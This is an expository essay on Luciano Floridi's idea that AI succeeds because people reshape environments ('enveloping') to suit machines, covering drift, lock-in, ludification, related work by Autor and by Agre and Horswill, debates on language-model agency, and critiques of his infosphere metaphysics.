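# Enveloping: the argument that AI succeeds because the world is rebuilt to suit it

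## Robot envelopes, the infosphere and the question of drift

Enveloping means changing a setting so that a machine of limited capacity can succeed in it. The philosopher Luciano Floridi took the word from industrial robotics and uses it to explain why so much artificial intelligence works. On his account, the machines have mostly stayed simple, and people have rebuilt a good part of the world around them. He also thinks this is risky, because people have to live in the rebuilt world too.

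Floridi's standard example is the dishwasher. Manufacturers mechanised washing-up by building a waterproof box rather than a humanoid robot that could stand at the sink and hold a sponge. Racks hold each plate at a fixed angle and a door keeps the water in, so the machine need do little more than heat, spray and drain the water. The same spray arm would soak the kitchen if it ran in an open sink. Floridi (2019) argues in *What the Near Future of Artificial Intelligence Could Be* that the machine succeeds because the box is an environment structured around its simple capacities.

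People still have to scrape the plates, load them, keep wooden spoons out of the dishwasher and empty the racks afterwards. The household adapts a little to the box, just as the engineers adapted the box to the spray arm, and most owners seem to find this worthwhile.

Humanoid robots can now do some of the work of cleaning dishes, but so far they still rely on the dishwasher. On 27 January 2026 the robotics company Figure released a demonstration of Helix 02, an AI model that controls the whole body of its humanoid robot. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a four-minute run across a full-sized kitchen without human intervention. The run took 61 separate actions, according to Ngo (2026), in *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task*. The robot unloaded a dishwasher, put the dishes away in cabinets, reloaded the machine and started it again. It did the work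 a person would normally do and left the washing to the machine. Neo, a $20,000 home humanoid from the company 1X, is meant to do the same chore but still needs help, as Merritt (2026) reported in February in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*.

Floridi is the founding director of Yale's Digital Ethics Center and a professor at Bologna, and previously held a chair at Oxford. He has published more than 300 works, according to Dartmouth's 2025 biographical page, *Luciano Floridi*, and four of them matter most here. *Children of the Fourth Revolution* (Floridi, 2011), an editorial in *Philosophy & Technology*, says that people had been enveloping the world for decades without fully realising it. The abstract of his 2013 conference lecture, *Enveloping the World*, presents digital technologies as forces that shape the environment, whereas most people still thought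 of them as tools. *The Fourth Revolution* (2014), his book for general readers, gives the idea a chapter of its own. The 2019 article, another editorial in *Philosophy & Technology*, ties enveloping to a forecast of where AI would succeed next.

### Two meanings of "envelope"

"Envelope" means different things in these texts. Robot engineers use it for a region of space. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, defines a robot's work envelope as the volume that all its possible programmed movements sweep out. This helps people near the robot decide where to stand.

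In 2011 Floridi stayed close to that usage, defining an envelope as the three-dimensional space that a robot can reach. The 2013 abstract gives "reach envelope" as another name for it. By the 2014 book he had changed the definition to the space within which a robot "can work successfully", and the 2019 article keeps that wording.

A robot can reach everything its task requires and still fail at the task. In the book, Floridi uses the example of a robotic lawnmower, whose owner has to lay a border wire around the lawn before the mower can do its job. Without the wire, the mower can reach the lawn, but it can also reach the tulips and quite possibly the road. The wire marks off the part of the garden where rolling forward and cutting whatever is there counts as doing the job properly. Similarly, a robot arm bolted to the counter beside a sink may be able to reach every plate and still break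 them all.

The later definition is also preferable because it covers software. Floridi applies the idea to online commerce and financial markets, where nearly all the relevant data are machine-readable and programs act on them in fractions of a second. A trading program has no arm whose reach could be measured in metres, but one can still ask in what setting it does its task successfully, and what people did to make the setting that way. An envelope, in the sense the argument needs, is therefore the bounded setting within which a machine can do its task successfully, whether the boundary is the wall of a box or a data format.

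In the newer sense of "envelope", the claim that AI succeeds because people envelop the world means that its success is due more to changes in the setting than to gains in the machine's ability. That might be false of a particular machine, and one can investigate it by asking what people altered, when, and how much it cost. In the older sense, the claim would mean that AI succeeds because more of the world lies within its reach, which would not explain how a dishwasher gets plates clean.

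The newer meaning has a drawback. If an envelope is by definition wherever a machine succeeds, then "machines succeed inside their envelopes" is trivially true of every machine. The more interesting claim is that machines succeed because people have done some enveloping, which means altering a place to suit the machine. A machine that copes with a place nobody has altered has an envelope in the newer sense, but nobody has done any enveloping. Machines with more sophisticated capacities should therefore need less enveloping, a trade-off Floridi describes in the 2019 article. How far that trade-off has shifted since then is an empirical question, and the answer will differ between a warehouse and a village road.

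### From the box to the infosphere

Enveloping was once confined to household appliances such as dishwashers and washing machines, in which the robot and its envelope are bought together, and to factories, where owners arranged the inside of the building around the robots. According to Floridi, it has since spread throughout the house, the office and the street, creating what he calls an AI-friendly "infosphere".

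The word dates from the 1970s and copies "biosphere", the region of the planet that supports life. In the modest sense that Floridi gives it, the infosphere is the whole environment of information: the items of information themselves, the people and programs that produce and use them, and the relations among all of these. It is wider than the internet. A paper ledger belongs to it, and so does a conversation across a shop counter. (Floridi also has a bolder use, on which "infosphere" can serve as a name for reality itself. Nothing about dishwashers depends on that.)

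A barcode shows how enveloping works on information. A shop assistant can recognise a tin of tomatoes by looking at it, but an ordinary till scanner cannot, so the manufacturer prints a barcode on the tin. This replaces a hard recognition problem with the easier one of reading lines. As Floridi remarks, the barcode is not for our eyes. The tin also carries text for people, and in this case the two don't interfere with each other.

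People have to live among labels, forms, records, web pages and streets, so when somebody reshapes one of these to suit a machine, everyone else who uses it gets the reshaped version. The inside of a dishwasher is also an envelope, but it doesn't affect people this way because nobody has to live in it.

### Drift

Floridi recognized this risk from the start, writing in 2011 that technologies might shape our surroundings and leave us to adjust because that is "the best, or sometimes the only, way to make things work".

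The 2014 book parodies this as a marriage between A, which stands for smart technology, and H, which stands for its human users. A does more and more of the housework but is inflexible, stubborn and intolerant of mistakes. H is adaptable, but is growing lazier and more dependent on A. Both want the marriage to last, and it does because the couple's life, including H's habits, comes to fit around A. Floridi says that A distorts H's behaviour "practically, if not purposefully", and adds that in our case divorce is not an option.

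"Distortion" is a loose word, though, and a reader who goes looking for it will find it everywhere. "Drift" can name something narrower. There is drift where three things hold together:

1. Somebody changed a setting for a machine's sake.
2. The setting now serves people worse in some need they have.
3. Such changes add up, and nobody chose the total.

Suppose a doctor's surgery installs an automatic system to route its telephone calls. The system cannot follow ordinary speech, so the surgery envelops the conversation by limiting callers to a choice of digits, such as one for appointments and two for prescriptions. Most callers get through faster, but a caller whose problem fits none of the options waits longer or gives up. If only the surgery does this, it is a nuisance. But the bank, the pharmacy, the council and the electricity company may all do the same, each for sensible reasons and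 each considering only its own calls. An old man with an unusual problem may then have nobody he can simply explain it to, even though no one decided that this should happen.

The lawnmower's wire, by contrast, is a harmless adaptation. The owner changed the garden to suit the mower, but the garden is as pleasant to sit in as before. Much enveloping is probably harmless in the same way.

Floridi also gives a harder case, the shape of rooms. People have lived happily in roundish places, from igloos to medieval towers. Most of us now live in squarish ones, which he attributes to mass-produced bricks and concrete and to the ease of making straight cuts with a mechanical circular saw. The inhabitants' preferences had little to do with it. Builders changed the setting to suit machines, and nobody chose the overall result. This is drift only if right-angled rooms serve some human need worse, and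 it is not obvious that they do. People lived in surroundings shaped by machines long before AI, and that is not in itself a reason to complain.

The example also shows a difficulty with the definition. "Worse" naturally means worse than before the change, but people get used to things. Someone who has never lived in a round house cannot miss it, and someone who has never reached a human being at the electricity company may not think of that as a loss. People can therefore overlook the losses from slow changes. They can also make the opposite error of treating any drift as proof that the enveloping was a mistake. Drift requires only that people lose out in *some* need, and the same change may leave most of them better off overall, as with the surgery's callers whose calls are now quicker.

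Drift also requires that nobody chose the total, so there is no decision about the total to revisit. Suppose instead that a city council debates whether to replace every staffed ticket office with machines, hears the objections and votes to go ahead. The decision may be a bad one and leave passengers worse off, but voters know whom to blame and what to reverse.

Whether people can reverse a change is a separate question. Lock-in is a state in which undoing an adaptation costs more than any single party will pay. Barcodes are an example. A grocer who gave them up would have to price every item by hand, replace the tills and find another way to track stock, while suppliers kept printing barcodes for everyone else. But hardly any shoppers are worse off because of barcodes, so this is lock-in without drift. The telephone menus are drift without lock-in, because any one of those organisations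 could have a person answering calls again next month for the price of a salary.

Lock-in matters because it bears on Floridi's advice, given in 2011 and again in the book, to reject the worst distortions, tolerate others knowingly, and design better technology by anticipating the demands it will make on people. He is most willing to tolerate a distortion when it is a temporary solution on the way to a better design. That is reasonable for a telephone menu, but much less reassuring for an adaptation that hundreds of organisations have come to rely on, because it will be temporary only if somebody is willing to pay to remove it.

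Drift, if it happens on any scale, is a structural risk, meaning one that arises from how AI changes incentives and surroundings. Discussions of AI risk often concern a system that fails or turns against its makers, or a person who uses a working system to do harm. Structural risk can grow even when every machine does what its designers intended and every user means well.

Floridi kept enveloping separate from predictions of catastrophe. He wrote in 2011 that it had nothing to do with a "sci-fi singularity", and in his 2014 book he promised that no artificial Spartacus would lead an uprising. He compared the machines of the time to toasters, which was not unfair then but has dated badly. The worry that people will adjust to machines never depended on that comparison. An inflexible machine can change the habits of the people around it without being clever, and a clever one may do so too if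 enough people come to depend on it. It is unclear whether the process stops at nuisances or could continue until people can no longer reverse it.

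## Floridi's argument that AI succeeds because its surroundings are adapted

Floridi makes much the same six-step argument in his 2011 editorial and his 2014 book, though he has never set it out as a list of premises.

1. AI research has two aims. One is to reproduce the results of intelligent behaviour, and the other is to produce intelligence itself.
2. The first has gone astonishingly well and the second has gone nowhere.
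3. People generally supposed that a machine would need some intelligence of its own to cope with a changing and unpredictable world.
4. Machines without intelligence now do a great deal in that world. They can do so because people have changed it to suit them.
5. These changes accumulate, and each one makes later machines more useful.
6. The machines are inflexible and people are flexible, so people may have to do the adjusting. Good design can avoid the worst of this.

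Floridi calls the first kind of research reproductive AI and the second productive AI. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is a success of reproductive AI. It found winning moves, but Floridi writes in the book that it was only as intelligent as a pocket calculator. He doesn't mean this as a criticism, because he thinks researchers should stop trying to imitate human thinking and aim for the same results by other means.

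The fourth step is doubtful because it treats intelligence and adapted surroundings as the only possible explanations of a machine's success. A machine might instead have become more capable without becoming intelligent. Floridi's own 2019 article mentions neural networks that learn from many photographs to recognise dogs they have never seen. A defender could reply that taking and sorting the photographs was a sort of preparation. That is true of the training, but the trained network can recognise a dog in a park where nobody has prepared anything.

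Evidence about particular machines can bear on four separate claims in this argument:

- *Success*: AI works mainly because people have adapted settings to it.
- *Growth*: such adaptations accumulate.
- *Burden*: people end up adjusting to the machines.
- *Steering*: design can prevent the worst of this.

Any of these claims could be false while the others are true. If a machine worked well without help at first, and businesses reorganised themselves around it anyway because it was cheap, the claim about growth would be true but the claim about success would be false. If one town adapted itself badly to one machine and nobody copied it, the townspeople would bear a burden, but there would be no growth.

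It is hard to say whether AI succeeds mainly because its surroundings are adapted, since success depends on the machine and the surroundings together. A dishwasher needs both its spray arm and its box, so it makes little sense to ask which of them mainly cleans the plates. One can still ask what caused a particular improvement. It came from the machine if this year's model succeeds in a setting where last year's fails, and from enveloping if the old model succeeds once someone has rearranged the setting. Where both changed at once, as they often do, there may be no clear answer as to which was mainly responsible.

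### Difficult tasks and complex tasks

Floridi's 2019 article also describes which tasks suit machines. He scores physical tasks from 0 to 1 on two scales, complexity and difficulty. Complexity is the computation a task requires, which computer scientists measure in steps and memory. Difficulty is the skill it requires, an idea he takes from research on human movement, which separates gross motor skills such as jumping from fine ones such as typing. He gives four examples, one for each combination of low and high complexity and difficulty.

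| Task | Difficulty (skill) | Complexity (computation) |
|---|---|---|
| Turning on a light | Low | Low |
| Tying shoelaces | High | Low |
| Washing dishes | Low | High |
| Ironing shirts | High | High |

Machines cope well with complex tasks but badly with difficult ones, so Floridi expects AI to succeed where engineers use enveloping to turn difficult tasks into complex ones. Shoelaces are an example. In 2017 the chief executive of Adidas, Kasper Rorsted, said that no technology existed for making a robot put the lace into a shoe. Nike had already launched a shoe in 2016 that needed no tying, because a sensor, a motor and a system of cables tightened it around the foot. Nike's engineers had removed the knot, so they didn't have to build nimble robot fingers. The new shoe has to calculate how hard to pull, but this takes little computing power.

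The map's difficulty scale is less precise than it looks. Floridi lists washing dishes among the tasks that call for fine motor skills, but soon afterwards puts it at the easy end because "even a philosopher like me can do it". By that standard, tying shoelaces is easy too. He seems to need a measure of how difficult a task is *for machines*, but that would change whenever the machines improved, and we could infer little about a task's place on the map now from its place in 2019. The map also leaves out tasks that take almost no motor skill, such as summarising a contract. This is not a mistake, since Floridi meant the map only for physical surroundings, but it excludes the best-known AI systems of recent years.

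Floridi allows for better machines, and expects some kind of equilibrium in the trade-off between a machine's capacities and the enveloping it needs. People can get the same result by improving the machine or altering its setting, and they will tend to choose whichever is cheaper. He thinks ingenuity, cost and what customers will tolerate limit which tasks people can envelop, but he sees no mathematical limit.

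This trade-off is a problem for the success claim. If machines keep improving, each job will need less adaptation, and eventually it will be hard to call adaptation the main reason the job gets done. The growth claim is safer, because total adaptation can grow even as each machine needs less. If the average machine needs half as much adaptation but people install five times as many machines, the total will be two and a half times as large.

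### Turning tasks into games

Enveloping changes the setting of a task, while ludification, the other way Floridi says AI can succeed, turns the task itself into a game whose rules define every possible move. He explains it by comparing chess with football. Nobody could move a bishop before chess had rules, because the rules make a piece of wood a bishop and generate all the legal moves. But people kicked balls about long before football had rules, and those rules only forbid some of the things a player might do, without listing every way to pass the ball.

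The difference matters because AI systems learn from data. Deep Blue relied partly on a database of grandmaster games. AlphaZero, a later program from the AI company DeepMind, received only the rules, which determined which moves were legal and who had won. It played against itself repeatedly and adjusted its play based on the results. In nine hours it played 44 million games and became the best chess player in the world. A 2018 reference collection drawn from the whole history of chess holds only about 6.3 million.

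Nobody knows the exact rules by which brain tumours grow, so a program cannot generate realistic tumours by following them, and researchers have to collect scans from patients. AI can still do well in such cases. DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London trained a system on 14,884 eye scans, and its recommendations about which patients to refer were at least as good as those of experts. Floridi predicted only that wherever people can turn an activity into a game like chess, AI will make its own data and become the best player on the planet. He expected researchers to work very hard at turning activities into such games.

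Mathematics looks like an ideal test of Floridi's account. Lean is a computer language for writing proofs so that a program can check every step. Its rules define which steps are legal, as the rules of chess do, and the program accepts or rejects a proof without human judgment. An AI system could keep generating attempts and learn from those that pass. If Floridi is right, AI should do its best mathematics in Lean.

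AI has done very well in mathematics, sometimes without rules that list every permitted move. In 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard on the problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. It wrote its proofs in natural language, and former medallists graded them. Mathematicians who write this way agree that certain moves are not allowed, but, as in football, there is no complete list of the permitted ones. They also leave out whatever they expect a reader to fill in.

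This does not refute Floridi. He said what would happen if people ludified a task, and never said that AI would fail at everything else. The result also does not show how the model acquired its skill. It could have practised on computer-checked problems and then used what it learned in prose. But nobody had to ludify the olympiad problems themselves before AI could solve them. Lean can still be useful afterwards to check proofs.

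Self-play is also more limited in Lean than in chess, where every game has a result that matters to the players. In Lean, a machine could derive correct but pointless theorems forever, with no way to identify from the rules which ones were worth having.

### Autor's two routes to automation

The economist David Autor described something close to enveloping in a 2014 paper on automation and jobs. He started from the philosopher Michael Polanyi's observation that people know more than they can tell. Most people who can ride a bicycle could not write down how they do it, and a programmer cannot write instructions for a skill that nobody can explain. In a 2015 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, John Danaher explains Autor's two ways around this problem. One is environmental control, in which engineers simplify the surroundings until a fairly stupid machine can manage,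 as they do with railway tracks. The other is machine learning, in which the machine works out its own rules from many examples.

Environmental control is more or less enveloping. Floridi's fourth step leaves out one possibility, machine learning, which adapts the machine to the world and doesn't require anyone to decide whether the machine is intelligent. Much of the 2019 article concerns the data used in machine learning, but Floridi does not treat machine learning as the obvious rival explanation of AI's success that it is.

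Neither route impressed Autor much. He thought learning systems were inconsistent, and pointed out that IBM's Watson answered "Toronto" to a question about US cities on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, though it went on to win. He expected people to keep their advantage in work that needs flexibility. His doubts about machine learning now look mistaken, but his distinction between the two routes is still useful.

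Danaher objected that the two routes need not be separate. Engineers could simplify a setting, collect data there and use the data to train better machines. If that happens, an envelope may be like the stabilisers on a child's bicycle, needed at first and later removed. The growth of enveloping would then be less certain than Floridi supposes, because people could remove old adaptations as the machines learned to do without them, though they might not.

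### The cook who needs no plan

Autor and Floridi both say that a simpler setting helps a machine, and the AI researchers Agre and Horswill worked out how in *Lifeworld Analysis* (1997). They define an environment as a pair (S, A), where S is a set of states and A is a set of actions that each change one state into another. A policy assigns an action to every state. A lifeworld is an environment described in terms of the customs that people or other agents keep up in it. For example, grocers keep butter in the dairy section, so a shopper can find it in a shop she has never visited.

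Their central idea is reduction. A complicated environment E′ reduces to a simpler one E if there is a mapping π, from the states of E′ to the states of E, that drops unimportant details without losing track of what actions do. For every action *a* in the simple environment there must be an action *a*′ in the complicated one such that, for every state *s*′,

π(*a*′(*s*′)) = *a*(π(*s*′)).

Acting first and then ignoring the details gives the same result as ignoring the details first and then acting. When this holds, any policy that works in the simple environment also works, once translated, in the complicated one, so the agent can be as simple as the simple environment allows.

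Their worked example is Toast, a program that simulates a short-order cook. An egg in its kitchen goes through a fixed series of states, from fresh to broken, beaten, cooked and (if the cook is careless) burnt. In each state, only one action moves the egg forward, so Toast doesn't need a plan. It checks the state of the egg, looks up the next action in a table, and stops when the egg is cooked.

Adding a whisk, which may be clean or dirty, turns the egg's five states into ten combinations. But a cook can always wash a whisk without affecting the egg, so Toast washes it whenever it needs a clean one and otherwise ignores it. Toast therefore only has to consider five states when deciding what to do with the egg.

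Ten eggs without a whisk would have nearly ten million combinations of states, and the cook would also have to remember which eggs it had started. One version of Toast avoids both problems with a convention that eggs in use stay on the counter or in the pan and idle eggs stay in the refrigerator. The program finds an egg in the work area and does the next step for that egg. It has no memory of its own because the eggs' positions show which ones are in use.

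This works only while everyone follows the custom. If a helpful waiter left tomorrow's eggs on the counter, Toast would cook them. Agre and Horswill admit that their analysis assumes people use objects in customary ways, and that in practice people improvise, for example by prying open a lid with the handle of a spoon.

Their account supports the idea that adapted surroundings make success easier, but it doesn't fit Floridi's map very well. Floridi says that enveloping may enormously increase the computation a machine has to do, as long as it reduces the skill required. In Toast's kitchen, good order reduces the computation. Nike's shoe fits Floridi's pattern, but a barcode is more like Toast's kitchen, because reading lines takes less computation than recognising a tin from a photograph. Enveloping therefore seems to trade difficulty for complexity only in some cases.

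Agre and Horswill also think that people depend on this kind of order as much as programs do. Nobody can see germs, so hospital staff treat a tongue depressor as clean if it is still in its paper wrapper and dirty if it is in the bin. Agre and Horswill trace the idea to the economist Herbert Simon, who argued in 1947 that organisations help people with limited powers of reasoning make good enough decisions by dividing up the work and fixing procedures. If this is right, needing adapted surroundings is not a sign of stupidity. People have always adapted their surroundings to their own limits, and enveloping adapts them to the limits of machines as well.

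### People inside the machine

Sometimes people cannot simplify the setting enough for a machine and have to do part of its work themselves. This is usually called human-based computation, and Floridi treats it as a consequence of enveloping. One of his examples is the CAPTCHA, the distorted string of letters that website visitors decipher to prove they are human. Its inventors later replaced the meaningless strings with words from scanned books that software had failed to read. The system recorded a reading when more than one visitor gave it, so people who only wanted to open an account were also helping to digitise books.

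Amazon's Mechanical Turk does this openly and for money. Customers post small jobs that computers cannot do, such as transcribing a recording, and workers anywhere in the world complete them for a fee. Amazon took the name from an eighteenth-century chess-playing automaton that had a man hidden inside. Twitter also used human judges to interpret searches. When the presidential candidate Mitt Romney mentioned Big Bird while promising to cut funding for public broadcasting, somebody had to recognise that people searching for Big Bird were now interested in politics rather than *Sesame Street*.

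These cases support the success claim, because some of the machines' apparent ability came from the people helping them. They also support the burden claim, though some do so much more strongly than others. Deciphering a smudged word takes a few seconds, but *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (Floridi, 2023) mentions contractors in Kenya who received less than $2 an hour to label harmful material for training ChatGPT, many of whom were traumatised by the work. Other people benefited from the better-behaved chatbot.

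Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to a discussion of Floridi's recent work reports that one contributor, Alessandro Blasimme, asks how far human beings are ends or means in enveloping. The answer probably depends on the case. A traveller who rates a hotel improves the data for a ranking program, but she also helps other travellers and may well enjoy doing it. It is harder to identify similar benefits for data labellers.

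### Who adjusts to whom

In Floridi's parable of the marriage between A, the machine, and H, the human user, H changes because H can and A cannot. This gives a reason to expect the burden of adapting to fall on users.

The parable leaves out whoever made A. Real machines are often inflexible because a company decided that flexibility would cost too much. H also stands for many people, and those who save work are not always those who have to adjust. A clinic that moves its bookings online may save its receptionists hours a week, while a patient called O'Brien finds that the form will not accept an apostrophe.

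O'Brien's apostrophe can also illustrate the three responses Floridi recommends, which he calls rejection, critical acceptance and proactive design. The clinic could reject the system and keep taking bookings by telephone. O'Brien could type "OBrien", knowing that the form is at fault and hoping for a better one. Or the programmers could consider in advance what people's names are like and write a form that accepts them. Proactive design is plainly the best of the three, and Floridi puts most of his hope in it. In the 2019 article, he adds that the real challenge will be governing digital technology, more than inventing it.

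Each response needs someone able to make it. O'Brien can't redesign the form, and the programmers may never hear from him. If forty organisations have forms that each misspell his name slightly differently, proactive design by one of them will not give him matching records. The steering claim is therefore easiest to believe when a single buyer or designer controls the setting and suffers when it works badly. It is much less obvious for the combined effect of many small changes, which is where drift would occur.

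Floridi's more recent remarks leave less room for rejecting enveloping. In a reply to the philosopher Massimo Durante in the Syndicate symposium, he says that digital technologies exert "relentless pressure" to make natural environments artificial, and that the question is how people manage this, not whether it will happen. He may be right about the trend, but the pressure comes from people who expect to gain from selling or installing the technology, and other people can sometimes refuse them. If people can never refuse, they can steer only the details of the change.

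### If the machines are intelligent after all

An obvious objection is that the second step of the argument is out of date. In 2008 Floridi was a judge for the Loebner Prize, a competition for programs that try to pass as human in conversation. One question was what is wrong with the sentence "The four capitals of the UK are three, Manchester and Liverpool". The program gave no useful answer. In the 2014 book Floridi concluded that computers deal only in uninterpreted data and cannot process meaning, and he recommended asking them questions that nobody could answer without understanding them. Current language models answer such questions easily, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. One could reasonably conclude that productive AI has arrived.

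Floridi replies that language models are a new form of agency, not of intelligence. In 2023 he wrote that they "do not think, reason or understand". In his account, they work statistically on the form of texts and so get results that people get by understanding the texts. He says humanity has "decoupled" acting successfully from being intelligent. He has kept to this position since. *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's announcement of one of his lectures, describes systems that solve problems and have serious consequences without understanding or intention. Public Seminar (2025) introduced a conversation with him by saying that solving a puzzle is still not the same as understanding it.

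The reply is consistent, but it may undermine Floridi's earlier argument. If no success could count as evidence of understanding, then the machines' failures in 2008 were not good evidence of its absence, as Floridi took them to be. He could say that failure shows a lack of understanding while success shows nothing, because there are many ways to succeed. But the test was supposed to rule out the other ways by asking questions that only a speaker with understanding could answer. Either no such questions exist and the test was never any good, or the machines have answered some of them.

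Maud van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* (2023), rejects the decoupling for a different reason, arguing that a language model produces meaningful text only together with a person, who chooses the prompt and judges the result. On this view, the agent is the pair, and one member of the pair is intelligent. Carrigan (2023), in *The unintelligent agency of generative AI*, similarly places the agency in the whole system and not in ChatGPT alone. This argument was more convincing when users had to guide a model through every paragraph. AI agents, which use tools or websites to carry out tasks in several steps, can now work for long stretches after a single instruction. A person still sets the goal, but we don't usually say that an employee lacks intelligence of her own because her manager chose the project.

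Van Lier also objects that Floridi's notion of an agent is too broad. In a 2004 paper, Floridi and J. W. Sanders counted anything that initiates a change in its environment as an agent, and accepted that on this definition a man called Jan does not differ from an earthquake. The 2023 article is more careful and contrasts language models with a sea wave, which makes a difference to the world but cannot learn to make a better one. This excludes earthquakes, but a thermostat that learns a household's habits would presumably still count as an agent. Wong (2025) objects that writers on the subject, including Floridi, assume without argument that artificial systems can act.

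In *Agents Without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) argue that agency emerges from social interactions and is not a property inside a model. They warn that calling models agents can shift blame away from the companies that make them. The same worry applies to the parable, which describes A as stubborn and mentions no manufacturer.

Some of the disagreement is about words. Striano remarks in *Can artificial agents act?* that whether solving problems counts as intelligence probably depends on how one defines intelligence. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) takes a sensible middle position between the claim that these models merely manipulate symbols and the claim that they think like people, which it describes as mirror images. It holds that the models show substantial functional understanding in bounded domains but lack a body and the ability to keep learning as they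 go.

We can assess the argument about enveloping without settling this dispute. A warehouse manager cares about what a machine can do in an unaltered building, and she can find that out without a theory of understanding. We can therefore set aside the premise that the machines are unintelligent and ask what is left of the four claims.

Dropping the premise that machines are stupid does the most damage to Floridi's claim that AI succeeds because its surroundings are adapted. He inferred the claim from that premise, and without it the claim has to be established separately for each machine. It looks doubtful for language models. Enveloping means changing a setting for a machine's sake, which describes the labelling work and the digitising of books. But people wrote most of the enormous amount of text online for one another, and it happened to be useful for training the models.

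The growth of enveloping does not depend on machines being stupid. If Agre and Horswill are right, intelligent agents also do better in well-ordered surroundings, so it may be worthwhile to adapt a place even to a very capable machine. It is uncertain whether people will do more or less of this as machines improve, because better machines need less help with each task but are given more tasks.

Burden loses at least part of the reason Floridi gave for it. Callers don't have to speak in digits to a machine that handles ordinary speech, so the machine is no longer as stubborn as the spouse in the parable. But people also adjust to a partner who is competent and always available. They forget how to do things for themselves, or arrange their affairs so that the partner can take over more of them. Floridi's H was already growing lazier and more dependent, and that could happen even if the machine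 were not stupid.

Enveloping may become easier to steer in one respect. In 2014 a company could often truthfully say that its customers had to adapt to the software because no software could adapt to them. That is less often true as machines become more flexible, so a form that rejects the name O'Brien is more clearly the result of somebody's choice.

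## What the infosphere claim adds, and what its critics say

Floridi's bolder use of "infosphere", as a name for reality itself, depends on the claim that reality consists of information. If the argument about enveloping also depended on that claim, a reader who didn't believe it could reasonably reject the argument too, including its examples of dishwashers and barcodes.

The word "infosphere" predates Floridi's use of it. In 1971 R. Z. Sheppard wrote in a book review for *Time* that people understand their infosphere about as well as fish understand water. He meant the smog of clichés from journalism, advertising and government. In *The Third Wave* (1980), Alvin Toffler used "info-sphere" more neutrally, for the channels through which a society produces and distributes information. Floridi said in a November 2007 lecture, *The Future Development of the Information Society*, that he had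 coined the word, but in his 2014 book he dates it to the 1970s.

Floridi's own contribution is the scope he gives the term "infosphere". In the lecture he predicted that it would stop meaning the space of information and become "synonymous with Being". Floridi (2013) says outright in *The Ethics of Information* that reality is "the totality of information".

Floridi uses "information" to mean structure, or patterns of difference, such as a black circle on a white surface, rather than messages. On this view, a stone is a cluster of differences together with the ways it can interact with other things, even if nobody ever learns anything from it. *The Philosophy of Information as a Conceptual Framework* (Floridi, 2010) compares ordinary objects to the icons on a computer screen, which are convenient for the user but are not what lies behind the screen.

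A more cautious version of the claim is that everything, people included, *can* be described as information. Floridi thinks that we always describe things at some "level of abstraction", which we choose to suit a purpose. A house has an architectural description and a financial one, and which one is right depends on what we want to know. Floridi (2008), in *Information Ethics*, seems to have the cautious version in mind when he says that we are not *just* informational organisms. This version is hard to deny and fairly harmless, and most of the critics are attacking the bold one.

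### Friction, inforgs and divers

Floridi thinks digital technology is "re-ontologising" the infosphere, meaning that it changes what things fundamentally are and not only how people use them. In an office with filing cabinets, the clerk and the files are different kinds of thing, and nothing happens to a file until somebody reads it. On a computer, the files and the program that sorts them are both strings of digits, so the program can work on the files directly.

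This lowers what Floridi calls ontological friction, the forces that oppose the flow of information and so determine how much effort it takes to get or send any. He puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. A perfect firewall lets nothing through and has a friction of 1, while a society becomes more "porous" as its friction approaches 0. Floridi does not explain in the lecture how to measure values in between.

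Junk mail is an easy example of friction falling. An advertiser had to pay for a million stamps to reach a million households by post, whereas an email costs almost nothing. Capurro (2008), in *On Floridi's Metaphysical Foundation of Information Ecology*, cites a forecast that more than 40 billion of the 97 billion emails sent each day in 2007 would be spam. Recipients installed filters, which restored some of the friction.

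As the filters suggest, friction depends on the person who meets it. The telephone menu at a doctor's surgery lowers friction for most callers but raises it for a few, and a single number for the whole exchange would not show that difference.

Floridi expected the difference between online and offline to disappear, and calls the resulting life "onlife". In 2007 he said we would know the change had arrived when a search engine could find our glasses in the house. People now attach trackers to their keys and look for them with a phone, and it is hard to say whether someone doing this is online or offline.

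People themselves are "inforgs", or connected informational organisms. Unlike a cyborg, an inforg needs no implants, because the change is in its surroundings and in how it understands itself. In *Artificial intelligence's new frontier*, Floridi (2008) presents this as the fourth revolution in human self-understanding. Copernicus removed us from the centre of the universe, Darwin put us among the animals, and Freud showed that we don't fully know our own minds. Turing's work suggests that we are informational organisms among others, and not very different from some of our machines.

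The 2007 lecture is unclear about who counts as an inforg. Floridi says that digital technology has revealed an informational nature that people already had, which would make a medieval hermit an inforg too. But he also offers the rule of thumb that you are an inforg if you spend more time connected than sleeping, which would exclude the hermit.

The same lecture contrasts two interfaces, and this contrast is more useful for thinking about enveloping. A dishwasher's control panel brings the machine into the user's world, while the user stays out of the hot, soapy space inside. Floridi thinks a digital interface does the opposite and lets the user into an environment that engineers have made. If so, a person filling in an online form is inside the engineered environment, as the plates are inside the dishwasher.

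In *A beautiful glitch*, a Covid-19-era essay for the tyre company Pirelli, Floridi describes digital technologies as the true natives of the infosphere, like fish in the sea, and humans as analogue organisms trying to adapt to it, like deep-sea divers. In 2007 he had instead compared people to the fish, and expected them to feel like fish out of water whenever they lost their connection.

The later picture, of people as divers, suits enveloping better because it suggests surroundings that favour programs and in which people need equipment. But it does not fit the bold claim that the infosphere is the whole of reality. A diver comes from outside the water and can leave it. If the infosphere is all of reality, people have always been inside it and are as native to it as any program.

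### Objections to the metaphysics

The philosopher Rafael Capurro called Floridi's infosphere a "Platonic fantasy". He objected that Floridi treats it as a separate, immaterial world, when digital technology is part of the everyday life of billions of people. He had some grounds for this reading, because Floridi had described the infosphere in a 2001 paper as the "atopic space of mental life". Capurro thought the mistake had practical consequences. Floridi had written that the digital divide affects individuals rather than societies, and Capurro answered that it affects whole continents.

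Floridi replied that the infosphere is "Being considered informationally", not a second realm. This answers the charge that he believes in two worlds, but not Capurro's other complaint, that Floridi claims to know what everything really is. In a rejoinder on his website, Capurro apologised for taking the infosphere to be essentially digital, but he still considered it Platonic metaphysics.

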